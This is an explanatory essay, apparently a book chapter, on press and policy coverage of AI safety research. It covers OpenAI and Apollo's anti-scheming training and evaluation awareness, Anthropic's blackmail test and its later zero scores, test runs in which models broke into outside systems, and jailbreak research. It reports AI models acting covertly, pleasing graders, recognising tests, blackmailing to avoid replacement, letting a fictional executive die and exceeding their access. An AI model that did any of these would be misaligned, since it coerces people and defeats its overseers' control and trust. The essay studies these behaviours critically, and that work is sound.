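The first two rows show a roughly 30-fold reduction. They don't show how often the models deceived ordinary users, because the researchers deliberately created situations in which covert action would be useful. The third row, from a separate OpenAI test, is closer to ordinary use. It includes cases such as ChatGPT claiming to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. In that test, the training removed only a little over half of the deception. OpenAI warns that the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable and says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

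### Better behaviour or better test-taking

Some serious failures remained. In rare cases, a trained model acted covertly without considering the principles, or considered them and acted covertly anyway. In a few cases, it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

Evaluation awareness was a bigger problem for interpreting the results, since both models more often mentioned being tested after the training. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the tests, and the improvement might be smaller in ordinary use.

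If the rates of stated test awareness and covert action cover the same mix of tests, stated awareness can't explain the whole reduction in covert action for either model. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of them, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its rate of covert action fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points.

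A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* raises the possibility that removing remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning leaves the recognition in place. The written reasoning was also hard to read, because it could run to many pages without a clear conclusion and the models used some ordinary words in odd ways. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning.

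### What the headlines led with

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its page *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) covers the study and lists 36 articles, which provide a ready-made sample of headlines. Four are about other subjects, three are reposts, and three come from WebProNews, which would otherwise count three times. Excluding these leaves 26 headlines from 17 to 22 September.

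For this comparison, a headline leads with the failure if it presents models as deceptive, or testing, monitoring or training as unreliable. It leads with the reduction if it presents a way to make deception rarer. Of the 26 headlines, 20 lead with only the failure. A typical one, from Android Headlines, is "Your Chatbot Might Be Lying to You on Purpose, OpenAI Says".

Four headlines mention both the deception and OpenAI's effort to reduce it. India Today's says that AI can lie and scheme but that OpenAI "has a way to reduce the risk", and Business Insider Japan's pairs the deception with the company's solution. The other two, from Telecinco and NoticiasDe.es, say that OpenAI is investigating the behaviour to reduce it, in wording so similar that they probably come from one agency report. Only The Hans India's *OpenAI Tests New Safeguard to Prevent AI from Lying and Scheming* leads with the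 fix alone. CNET's headline asks whether AI is capable of scheming and fits neither group. None of the 26 headlines gives the size of the reduction.

Some of these choices are debatable. ZDNet's headline is about models recognising tests, The Decoder's is about monitoring, and Mashable's is about why scheming is happening. Not counting those three, 17 of the 26 headlines still lead with the failure. So do all six headlines left out as reposts or WebProNews articles.

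The source of the sample is a bigger limitation, because a monitor of incidents and hazards may over-represent articles about failures. It also missed at least three articles. Crouse's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* (2025), in eWeek, led with the reduction, while Datamation's *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals* (2025) led with the failure. SlashGear's *OpenAI Explains Why Trying To Stop AI 'Scheming' Is So Tricky* emphasised how hard the problem is to fix. Counting headlines also gives a small site the same weight as one with millions of readers.

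The opening paragraphs were more balanced than the headlines. The table compares five articles with the two organisations' announcements. The second-to-last column shows whether each text includes the 30-fold reduction or the rates behind it, and the last column shows whether it includes the smaller reduction in realistic conversations.

| Text | Headline leads with | Opening paragraph leads with | 30-fold reduction | Smaller reduction |
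|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Reduction | Both | Yes | No |
| Crouse (eWeek) | Reduction | Failure | Yes | No |
| The Hans India | Reduction | Both | No | No |
| Gizmodo's *‘AI Scheming’* | Failure | Both | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | Failure | Both | Yes | No |
| Tangermann, in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* (Futurism) | Failure | Failure | Yes | No |

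Crouse described the new method in the second paragraph. The Datamation article and Gulf News' *AI that lies?* opened with only the failure. These articles are a small convenience sample, but they show that a reader who went past the headline had a good chance of learning about the fix.

Both organisations' opening paragraphs mentioned the deception before the training, so journalists didn't invent that order. OpenAI begins its main text by calling scheming "a significant risk that we've been studying". In the next sentence, OpenAI says it has developed a method to reduce scheming, but most headline writers left that out. The OECD monitor's AI-generated summary of the study doesn't mention the training either.

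### Was the coverage unfair?

A 30-fold reduction in scheming means little to someone who has never heard of scheming. Technology readers could have learned about it nine months earlier from Axios' *AI's spooky "scheming" skill* (2024), or in June 2025 from *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, a report by Urbain (2025) for the news agency AFP. Most people had probably read neither, so an article for the general public had to explain the problem before the fix.

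Apollo Research found covert behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but the researchers had tried the training on only two models, both from OpenAI. A journalist could reasonably decide that an industry-wide problem was bigger news than an early method that one company had tested on its own models. Apollo Research itself called the method "not sufficient for future models".

Headlines that got the results wrong are harder to defend. Cybernews wrote that models "will lie and misbehave to achieve their own goals", although Apollo Research had found no evidence that they were proactively pursuing long-term goals of their own. Tangermann wrote that the training had "backfired" and that OpenAI had found it was teaching its models to deceive people more effectively. OpenAI had described that as a way such training can fail, but the researchers did not find that it had happened,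 and covert actions fell by about 97% in their tests. They couldn't rule it out completely, because a model that hides its scheming better can look the same from outside as one that has stopped. The Spanish-language site WWWhat's new made the same mistake in its headline, so two of the 26 headlines reported a partial success as a failure.

Gizmodo handled the same warning better. It quoted OpenAI's sentence about models learning to scheme more covertly and asked whether the models were scheming less or only hiding it better. It reported that the researchers believed the models were scheming less.

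None of the five articles in the table included the result from realistic conversations, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. That result would have made the fix look much less impressive, and it was closer to readers' experience with ChatGPT. All four articles that gave numbers used the more favourable ones, which doesn't fit a simple bias towards bad news. The 30-fold figure was easy to repeat, and OpenAI gave it well before the smaller reduction, which needs an explanation of why the two tests differ.

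Articles about the danger still use the study as a source. *Is AI ‘scheming’ against us?* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, introduces the study by quoting OpenAI's sentence about the significant risk.

### What happens after more training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so a fix is of limited use if a later stage removes it. To test whether theirs would last, the researchers gave the trained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding. Its rate of covert action more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.8%, but about 94% of the original reduction remained. The model also began to treat the principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules. Of the five articles, only The Decoder's mentioned this test. It reported that deceptive actions had increased again, but not how small the increase was.

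One round of extra training on one model doesn't show what would happen over many rounds. Apollo Research recommends checking for such losses whenever developers combine anti-scheming training with other training, and suggests alternating the two might help.

The researchers also tried the method on a version of o4-mini that they had first trained to pursue a hidden goal. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but further red-teaming still found cases in which the model put it ahead of the principles. The researchers had not tried to make this model resist the training, and a model that understood it was in training and wanted to keep its goal might be harder to change. That possibility became a more practical concern in October 2026, when Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a later model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its future behaviour.

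Later work gives more reason to doubt that good test results will hold in ordinary use. The 2025 study had already found that evaluation awareness could rise without any anti-scheming training. During an experimental OpenAI training run that targeted only capabilities, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A few weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research had a similar doubt about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

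In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their products makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour was becoming rarer in leading models, and the researchers asked whether the models were becoming aligned or just getting better at pleasing the grader. A model that had learned only to please its grader could follow anti-scheming rules as long as it expected a reward for doing so.

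## The blackmail test and the zero scores that followed, 2025–2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its report on the model's risks described a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer. Within weeks the story had reached newspapers and the US Congress. A year later, Anthropic announced that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the same kind of test. Because the failure and the fix come from the same company, they can be compared more directly than most. But some of the later models recognised the test, which makes the zero scores hard to interpret.

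### An affair in the inbox

Anthropic placed Opus 4 in a made-up company and gave it access to email, as Fortune (2025) reported. From the emails, the model could learn that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

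In June, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. The table combines rates from Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, with others from the news site iAfrica.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | Main |
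| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | Adapted |

Anthropic left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because the models misread the prompts or made things up. Their low rates come from a changed version of the test, so those rates don't show that the models would have behaved better in the original.

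In a more extreme scenario, an executive's life depended on an emergency alert that the model could cancel. Most of the models were willing to cancel it when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely to occur than the blackmail scenario.

Anthropic was open about the limits of the blackmail test too, writing that its researchers had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". In real use, a model would usually have other options, such as raising its concerns with someone. The models also normally refused harmful requests.

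### Something to describe to policymakers

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk of misaligned AI. Willison (2026) reprinted the remark on his blog.

Futurism wrote that leading models blackmailed "at an astonishing rate". An eWeek article by Harvey (2025), in *When AI Goes Rogue*, was titled "Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be". That title overstates the behavior of a model that blackmailed in 1% of runs.

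The most famous number was also misreported. Çelebi (2025), in *Anthropic finds*, wrote that "96% of top AI models" chose blackmail over shutdown. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, actually each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The figure can't be a share of the 16 models tested, because 96% of 16 is 15.36, which isn't a whole number.

Other accounts were more careful. Nolan quoted Anthropic's warning about binary choices before describing the test. LawAI, a law and AI research group, used the 96% figure to support long-standing warnings about AI, but noted that the models had reason to believe ethical strategies would fail. From the first week, readers could learn about the test's limits, though probably not from a headline.

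### The hearing

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified at a House hearing about competition with China. He brought up the blackmail test before any lawmaker asked about it, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). Clark said that Anthropic had produced the behaviour in an extreme experiment and that nobody had yet seen it in the real world, but he called it "emblematic of the kind of risk that powerful AI presents".

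Clark then used the example to argue that the government should build its own capacity to test AI models. He also said the United States could manage such risks at home but not in China. The test gave little support for that contrast, since the Chinese model in the study blackmailed less often than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic had not yet shown that it could fix the problem.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about the emergency-alert scenario, in which an AI called Alex let a man called Kyle die. He didn't mention that Kyle was fictional. Clark put the test's limits on the record, answering that Anthropic placed its models in "edge-case scenarios" and studied what they did. Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes", and Clark agreed.

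Krishnamoorthi had also displayed an example of good behaviour. When his staff asked for a blog post promoting anorexia, Claude refused and DeepSeek's model agreed. By the rule of three, one refusal is very weak evidence that a model is safe, but it could still hold a committee's attention because it fitted on a poster next to DeepSeek's failure.

According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up the blackmail test and the sleeper agents experiment and asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic published its research, and added that the country should encourage more such work and study Chinese models closely. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better".

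Dunn had a point, because he asked about a danger and Clark described a process for studying dangers. As thezvi also objects, publishing a failure doesn't explain why nobody should worry about it. Clark could not cite a finding that the behaviour was rare or that Anthropic had fixed it, because no such finding existed in June 2025.

### Did Anthropic engineer the result?

*Teaching Claude Why*, a later report by Anthropic researchers (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), includes samples of models' reasoning that show how few options one version of the scenario left them. The company's leaders had approved the replacement, a colleague had already argued against it and failed, and the model could do little except read and send email. The model's assigned goal was to serve American interests, and the replacement would prevent it from pursuing that goal. One model reasoned that using the affair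 was "an ethical gray area", but that the stakes were high.

Still, the model could always avoid blackmail by accepting its replacement. In another sample, a model considered five options and chose to accept it, reasoning that the company had followed a legitimate process and that people should shut down an AI willing to blackmail its operators. The scenario's design can explain the high blackmail rate, but it doesn't excuse a model for choosing blackmail when it had a harmless option.

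The test is therefore a valid counterexample to the claim that safety training had taught these models never to blackmail anyone. It doesn't measure how often they would do it in an ordinary office. People who dismiss the test as rigged and people who expect a 96% blackmail rate at work both treat it as an estimate of everyday risk.

In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on strategic deception more broadly, citing the blackmail scenario as one of several examples. They argue that such research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions and, without good reason, uses words that imply a human mind. The ape-language researchers discussed in the TaskRabbit case had made the same mistakes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and this became famous as evidence of language. But researchers wrote down the feats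 that impressed them most, without checking whether those feats could have happened by chance.

They also failed to consider more mundane explanations. Nim, another chimpanzee, produced a "sentence" of 16 signs that was just repeated requests for an orange. He may only have learned that more signing brought more treats. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to state in advance what would count as scheming and what else could produce the same behaviour. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

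One null result in ape-language research travelled very far. Herbert Terrace, who led the work with the chimpanzee Nim, recorded every interaction, found that the trainers had been prompting the signs, and published his negative results. Funders then withdrew from the whole field. The result probably travelled further because Terrace had a good story of his own, about a believer who changed his mind after watching the tapes.

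The blackmail study is less open to the charge of relying on anecdotes than the TaskRabbit episode, because Anthropic ran the test many times on many models. The demand to consider other explanations is harder to answer, since the models might have been trying to preserve themselves or might have been continuing a story.

Kutasov and colleagues later found evidence for the second explanation. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. This is less sinister than a will to survive, but an agent that mistakes a real situation for fiction could still send a blackmail email.

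Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reply to the charge of artificiality in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to their original study. They describe their simulations as early warning signs and point to a real incident. An AI agent had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting program, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into accepting the change.

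The incident makes coercion by AI agents seem much less far-fetched. But it is one anecdote, and the agent made its attack in public over rejected code, with no secret affair and no threat of replacement. The follow-up's methods are a stronger reply to Summerfield and colleagues. The researchers published the transcripts, gave error bars, compared variations of the scenarios and looked for signs that models had recognised a test. One co-author works at the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique.

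### How Anthropic reduced the rate

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the test. In the longer version, Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, so the models had little practice in behaving well while using tools and pursuing a goal on their own.

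The researchers tried the obvious fix, which was to train on situations like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. After training on these, Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

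Next they changed the answers by prompting the model to think about its values while it wrote them. They then removed that prompt and trained Sonnet 4 on the results. The examples used the same kind of scenario, and the model in them still resisted, but now it explained why. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of examples lowered it to about 1%.

One experiment used training examples that looked nothing like the test. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice. Claude had nothing to gain, no tools and no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Training on this advice worked as well as training on the large set of test-like scenarios, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text.

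| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Average rate in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 1% |
| Giving ethical advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |
| Giving ethical advice, with a final rewrite | About 1% |

In the final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step, advice training barely improved on no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the advice data reduced the rate to zero, but they later credit the rewrite with a 19-fold reduction from 19%, which implies a rate of 1%.

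In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of which concerned blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the researchers expect that more documents would lower it further. The starting rate differs from the 22% above because this experiment used a different model and measured only blackmail.

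The gains also survived further training. The researchers trained several versions of a small model further with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead. That is encouraging, but this was an easier test than training for coding or other skills, because the further training was itself meant to make the models safer. Training for other skills had slightly weakened the effects of anti-scheming training in OpenAI's o4-mini.

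### Coverage of the zero

The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that newer Claude models had stopped blackmailing in tests, and described the stories and the constitution in some detail. Assurance results have rarely reached a general newspaper in the cases so far. This one was easier to follow than the sleeper-agent probes, because readers already knew about the blackmail and didn't need to learn about activations to understand that it had stopped.

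Nobody seems to have counted the articles about each result, and the handful discussed here can't replace a count. But the blackmail study had clear advantages in getting attention. It covered models from most of the big developers, while the zero scores came from one company testing its own models. The study also reached a congressional committee within about a week. A lawmaker who wanted to mention the zero scores would have had to explain the blackmail first, and the audience might well have remembered only the blackmail.

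### How much the zero proves

The announcement's perfect record of zero scores starts with Haiku 4.5, a model whose blackmail results Anthropic had declined to trust seven months earlier. Anthropic's October 2025 report on the model left out the full results for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had often said in all three kinds of scenario that it was probably in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the test when it didn't say so, and wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real situations of that kind.

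That starting point is also a problem because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem by lowering the measured rate without much improving the model's behavior elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 came close to zero on blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which followed it in the series of zeros.

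The scores of Opus 4.5 and later models don't have that weakness, but these models may have been trained on accounts of the blackmail test. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 couldn't have been, because the main part of their training ended before Anthropic published the study. The story of Kyle's affair is now all over the internet, and a model trained on many articles about it could easily predict what the testers hope to see.

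More runs wouldn't help much, because they would be far from independent. According to the Haiku 4.5 report, the suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios.

Newer models still suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it would have behaved worse without the suspicion, but it does make a perfect score on a famous test less informative.

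Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In one scenario that Lynch and colleagues tried on 12 models, the model that misbehaved most also wrote most often that it might be in a test. It misbehaved secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced this suspicion and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, a difference too small to mean anything. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may even play the villain because of it. Evaluation awareness can therefore weaken the evidence from failed tests as well as from passed ones.

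The training experiments are better evidence than the zero score. Sonnet 4 couldn't have read about the test, the advice data didn't resemble it, and the rate still fell from 22% to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. These results suggest the training changed more than the model's skill at this test. But they involve fairly small models from one company, and no outside group has reported the same result with another company's.

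Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that the zero score is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations", and that their tests can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

### Why a search can't give a rate

Lynch and colleagues found such scenarios for current models in 2026, when they looked for failures other than blackmail in models from several developers, including Claude models with perfect scores on the blackmail test. They reported how often each failure occurred but warned readers not to treat the figures as reliable estimates or use them to rank the models.

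Failure rates from these tests are hard to interpret because of how researchers find the failures. They think of a scenario, try it, adjust the details and keep the versions that produce something interesting. Suppose a team tries 50 scenarios, with 20 runs each, and the model misbehaves in only one scenario, in 15 of its 20 runs. The team can truthfully report a failure rate of 75% for that scenario, but the rate across all 1,000 runs was 1.5%. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use, because the team chose all 50 scenarios hoping to see a failure.

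Comparing models on this scenario is also unreliable, because if researchers adjust a scenario until one model fails, they may find that model's weak spot and miss other models' weak spots. Another model could score well on this scenario and badly on a slightly different one that nobody wrote. The sample was also small, at 20 runs per model. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, a model that never failed in those runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 16% in that exact scenario.

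The same caution applies to the 2025 figures. Anthropic first published the blackmail scenario as a test of Claude Opus 4 and then extended it to other companies' models, so Claude may top the table partly because the researchers had it in mind when they designed the test.

### What disclosure costs

Anthropic chose to publish the blackmail result, and its own model became the one people associate with blackmail. A company that ran no such test, or kept the results to itself, would have avoided those headlines. But publishing also helped Anthropic, because Clark could use the test to argue for policies the company wanted, and Krishnamoorthi held up Claude as an example of how AI should work.

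Disclosing a real incident can carry more risk for a company. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, also during tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The decision could come in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

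Euronews reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had begun by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A second round of questions covered how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had answered by late November, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson declined to disclose the number of incidents.

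The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but so far it has found no violation and imposed no fine. The models did break into other organisations' systems, so the Commission had a duty to investigate, and it would be unfair to call the investigations a punishment for honesty. But the companies' openness made the Commission's work easier, and a competitor that had a similar incident and did not announce it may have received no questions.

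This could affect which failures the public hears about. If admitting an incident leads to an investigation and keeping quiet usually leads to nothing, companies have a reason to look less hard or write less down. Public counts of failures would be too low, and they would be lowest for the least open companies. The AI Office's complaint about insufficient documents suggests that companies could limit the consequences of admitting an incident by disclosing more at the start, but they can't know in advance how much will be enough.

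The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and 黃 quotes two opposing readings of that exemption from Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly doesn't apply to such activities. An unnamed Commission official agrees that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but says they can apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as may have happened at Hugging Face, which has customers there. On the official's reading, Anthropic could still publish a test like the one with Kyle's emails without risking a fine, because nothing in it left the simulation.

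## Jailbreaks and the tests of safeguards against them, 2023–2026

People outside the AI companies have found a great many jailbreaks, because finding one can take only an account and some patience. Anthropic's blackmail result, by comparison, required researchers to build a fictional scenario with a company, an affair and an inbox. More recently, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have measured how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. Some of their tests produced both a failure and a reassuring number, and journalists had to choose which to put in the headline.

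### The July 2023 paper

On 27 July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) presented an automated way to produce jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues developed it on models anyone can download, and it also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Fast Company Middle East credits Wired with the first report. The New York Times published a story by Metz (2023) the same day and ran it in the next morning's business section.

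The researchers had told the three companies about the result earlier that week, and none disputed it in their statements to Metz. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working to make its models more robust. Google said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails. Anthropic said it was looking for ways to stop such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". The companies could block the paper's specific jailbreaks, but Zico Kolter, one of its authors, saw "no obvious solution" to the general problem. Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin professor who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" and thought more discoveries like it could lead to legislation.

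The trade press also covered the story, with headlines such as TechTarget's *Researchers bust ChatGPT guardrails, question gen AI safety* and McKay's *Sure, I'll Help You Build a Bomb*. Outlets could easily illustrate the story by printing a sample jailbreak, which looks like a line of gibberish. Metz also retold the four-month-old TaskRabbit story but left out ARC's finding that GPT-4 could not replicate itself.

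Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the paper, have also worked on guarantees, Kolter on the 2019 randomised smoothing paper and Fredrikson later on *LipNeXt*. Their certificates for image classifiers stayed within research, while their jailbreaks were in the New York Times within a day. The researchers' standing can't explain that difference, but the subject explains much of it, because chatbots were new and popular in 2023 and few people had reason to worry about invisible changes to photographs. Jailbreaks are also more interesting to watch, since nothing would happen in a live demonstration of a certificate. Kolter (2023) opened a talk to alignment researchers that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, with a live demonstration because "it's much more fun if you see it live".

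The paper also became evidence in an existing argument over open models. Meta had just released its LLaMA 2 model for anyone to download. The Center for AI Safety, where some of the paper's authors worked, called the attack another risk of that decision in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*. Supporters of open models could draw the opposite lesson, since studying open models had helped researchers find a weakness in closed ones.

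### Rando's case against more jailbreaks

Researchers later published many more jailbreaks, and four of the ten papers listed for 2024 in the TU Berlin citation ranking were about them. The ranking covers security conferences, so it leaves out the 2023 paper, which came out as a preprint.

Javier Rando, lead author of the paper that called robustness to small image changes a "toy" problem, thinks most of this later work teaches little. In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, a series run by the machine-learning conference, Rando compares jailbreak research to the old competition for the best score on ImageNet. A typical paper takes a model that researchers already know how to break and shows that a variation on the method works 5% more often. Rando asks researchers to consider whether they have found a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit an old one. Getting past a company's latest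 patch also adds little, because everyone knows that patches don't fix the underlying weakness. Rando would rather see attacks on defences that are claimed to be robust, or on new kinds of product, such as agents. For any other jailbreak, Rando thinks a researcher needs "a very good reason" to start.

As evidence, Rando points out that researchers still test defences against the 2023 attack rather than its slightly improved successors. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2023 attack among those its filter can help to stop.

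Some colleagues objected to Rando that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees, but thinks essays like this one still encourage authors to reflect. Others argued that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this too, but would steer people towards more promising problems where possible.

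Real systems are getting more robust, so the objection that the field may be making progress is harder to dismiss. Rando concedes the improvement but attributes most of it to extra components that companies put around their models and that outsiders can't inspect. People have still broken every system in some way, and the secrecy makes it harder to tell whether anyone understands the problem better.

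Rando doesn't count how many papers are trivial, so "most" is an expert's impression. But the reasoning is sound. If a company says its training prevents a certain kind of harmful answer, one jailbreak refutes the claim, and a hundredth jailbreak of the same model adds almost nothing. Attacks become more valuable again when a company releases a new defence and makes a new claim for it. Attacks on successive products can also show whether the products are becoming harder to break.

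### Two demonstrations for Congress

On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building to demonstrate the dangers of AI. According to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments.

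In *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI*, MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes its two exhibits. One placed automated phone calls in a synthetic voice. The other showed a model concealing its preferences when it detected human oversight. The group asked for watermarks in synthetic speech, mandatory outside audits of leading models, and proof of safety before a company starts development.

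Two days after the exhibition, Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's director, was confident that it would "help motivate Congress to pass legislation", but this was a hope rather than a result. Foster's attendance isn't evidence of influence either, because he had supported the exhibition and gave its opening remarks.

In the second demonstration, on 22 April 2026, a Department of Homeland Security research centre briefed House members behind closed doors. The members could question US and foreign AI models with their safeguards removed. Several members spoke to Politico afterwards, and the House Committee on Homeland Security reprinted the story, *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

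Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, had asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Andy Ogles, who chairs the subcommittee on cybersecurity, was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain. August Pfluger of Texas called it "really scary". None of them named a bill, hearing or demand on a company that would follow, and the committee's page lists no next step. Fourteen months after the first demonstration, Politico described federal AI regulation as slow-moving.

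The briefing showed that anyone who can get hold of a model with its safeguards removed can get dangerous-sounding answers from it. It didn't test the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT. Calling the briefing's models "jailbroken" blurs the difference between removing safeguards and getting past them. The researchers' comparison also gave a little evidence that safeguards work. When they asked for a plan to attack the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary, the model that still had its safeguards refused. Politico reported the refusal, but no lawmaker it quoted mentioned it. The story also doesn't say whether anyone checked that the answers were correct, and getting a bomb recipe in three seconds doesn't show that it works.

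The OECD's monitor of AI harms then recorded the briefing. Its AI-generated entry, *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions*, classifies the event as an "AI Incident" because of "realized harm", although only the officials and lawmakers at the briefing received the instructions.

If Congress does pass an AI law, it will be hard to attribute the law to either demonstration. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a broad voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's political influence in the November 2026 elections. The House Democratic leader has said that AI regulation will be a top priority for the new majority. The backlash is at least as plausible a cause as a private briefing in April.

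### Anthropic invites attackers

Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks is a set of filters it calls *constitutional classifiers*. These are separate AI models that read what users send and what the chatbot writes, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trained them on examples that an AI generated from written rules about what to allow and block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

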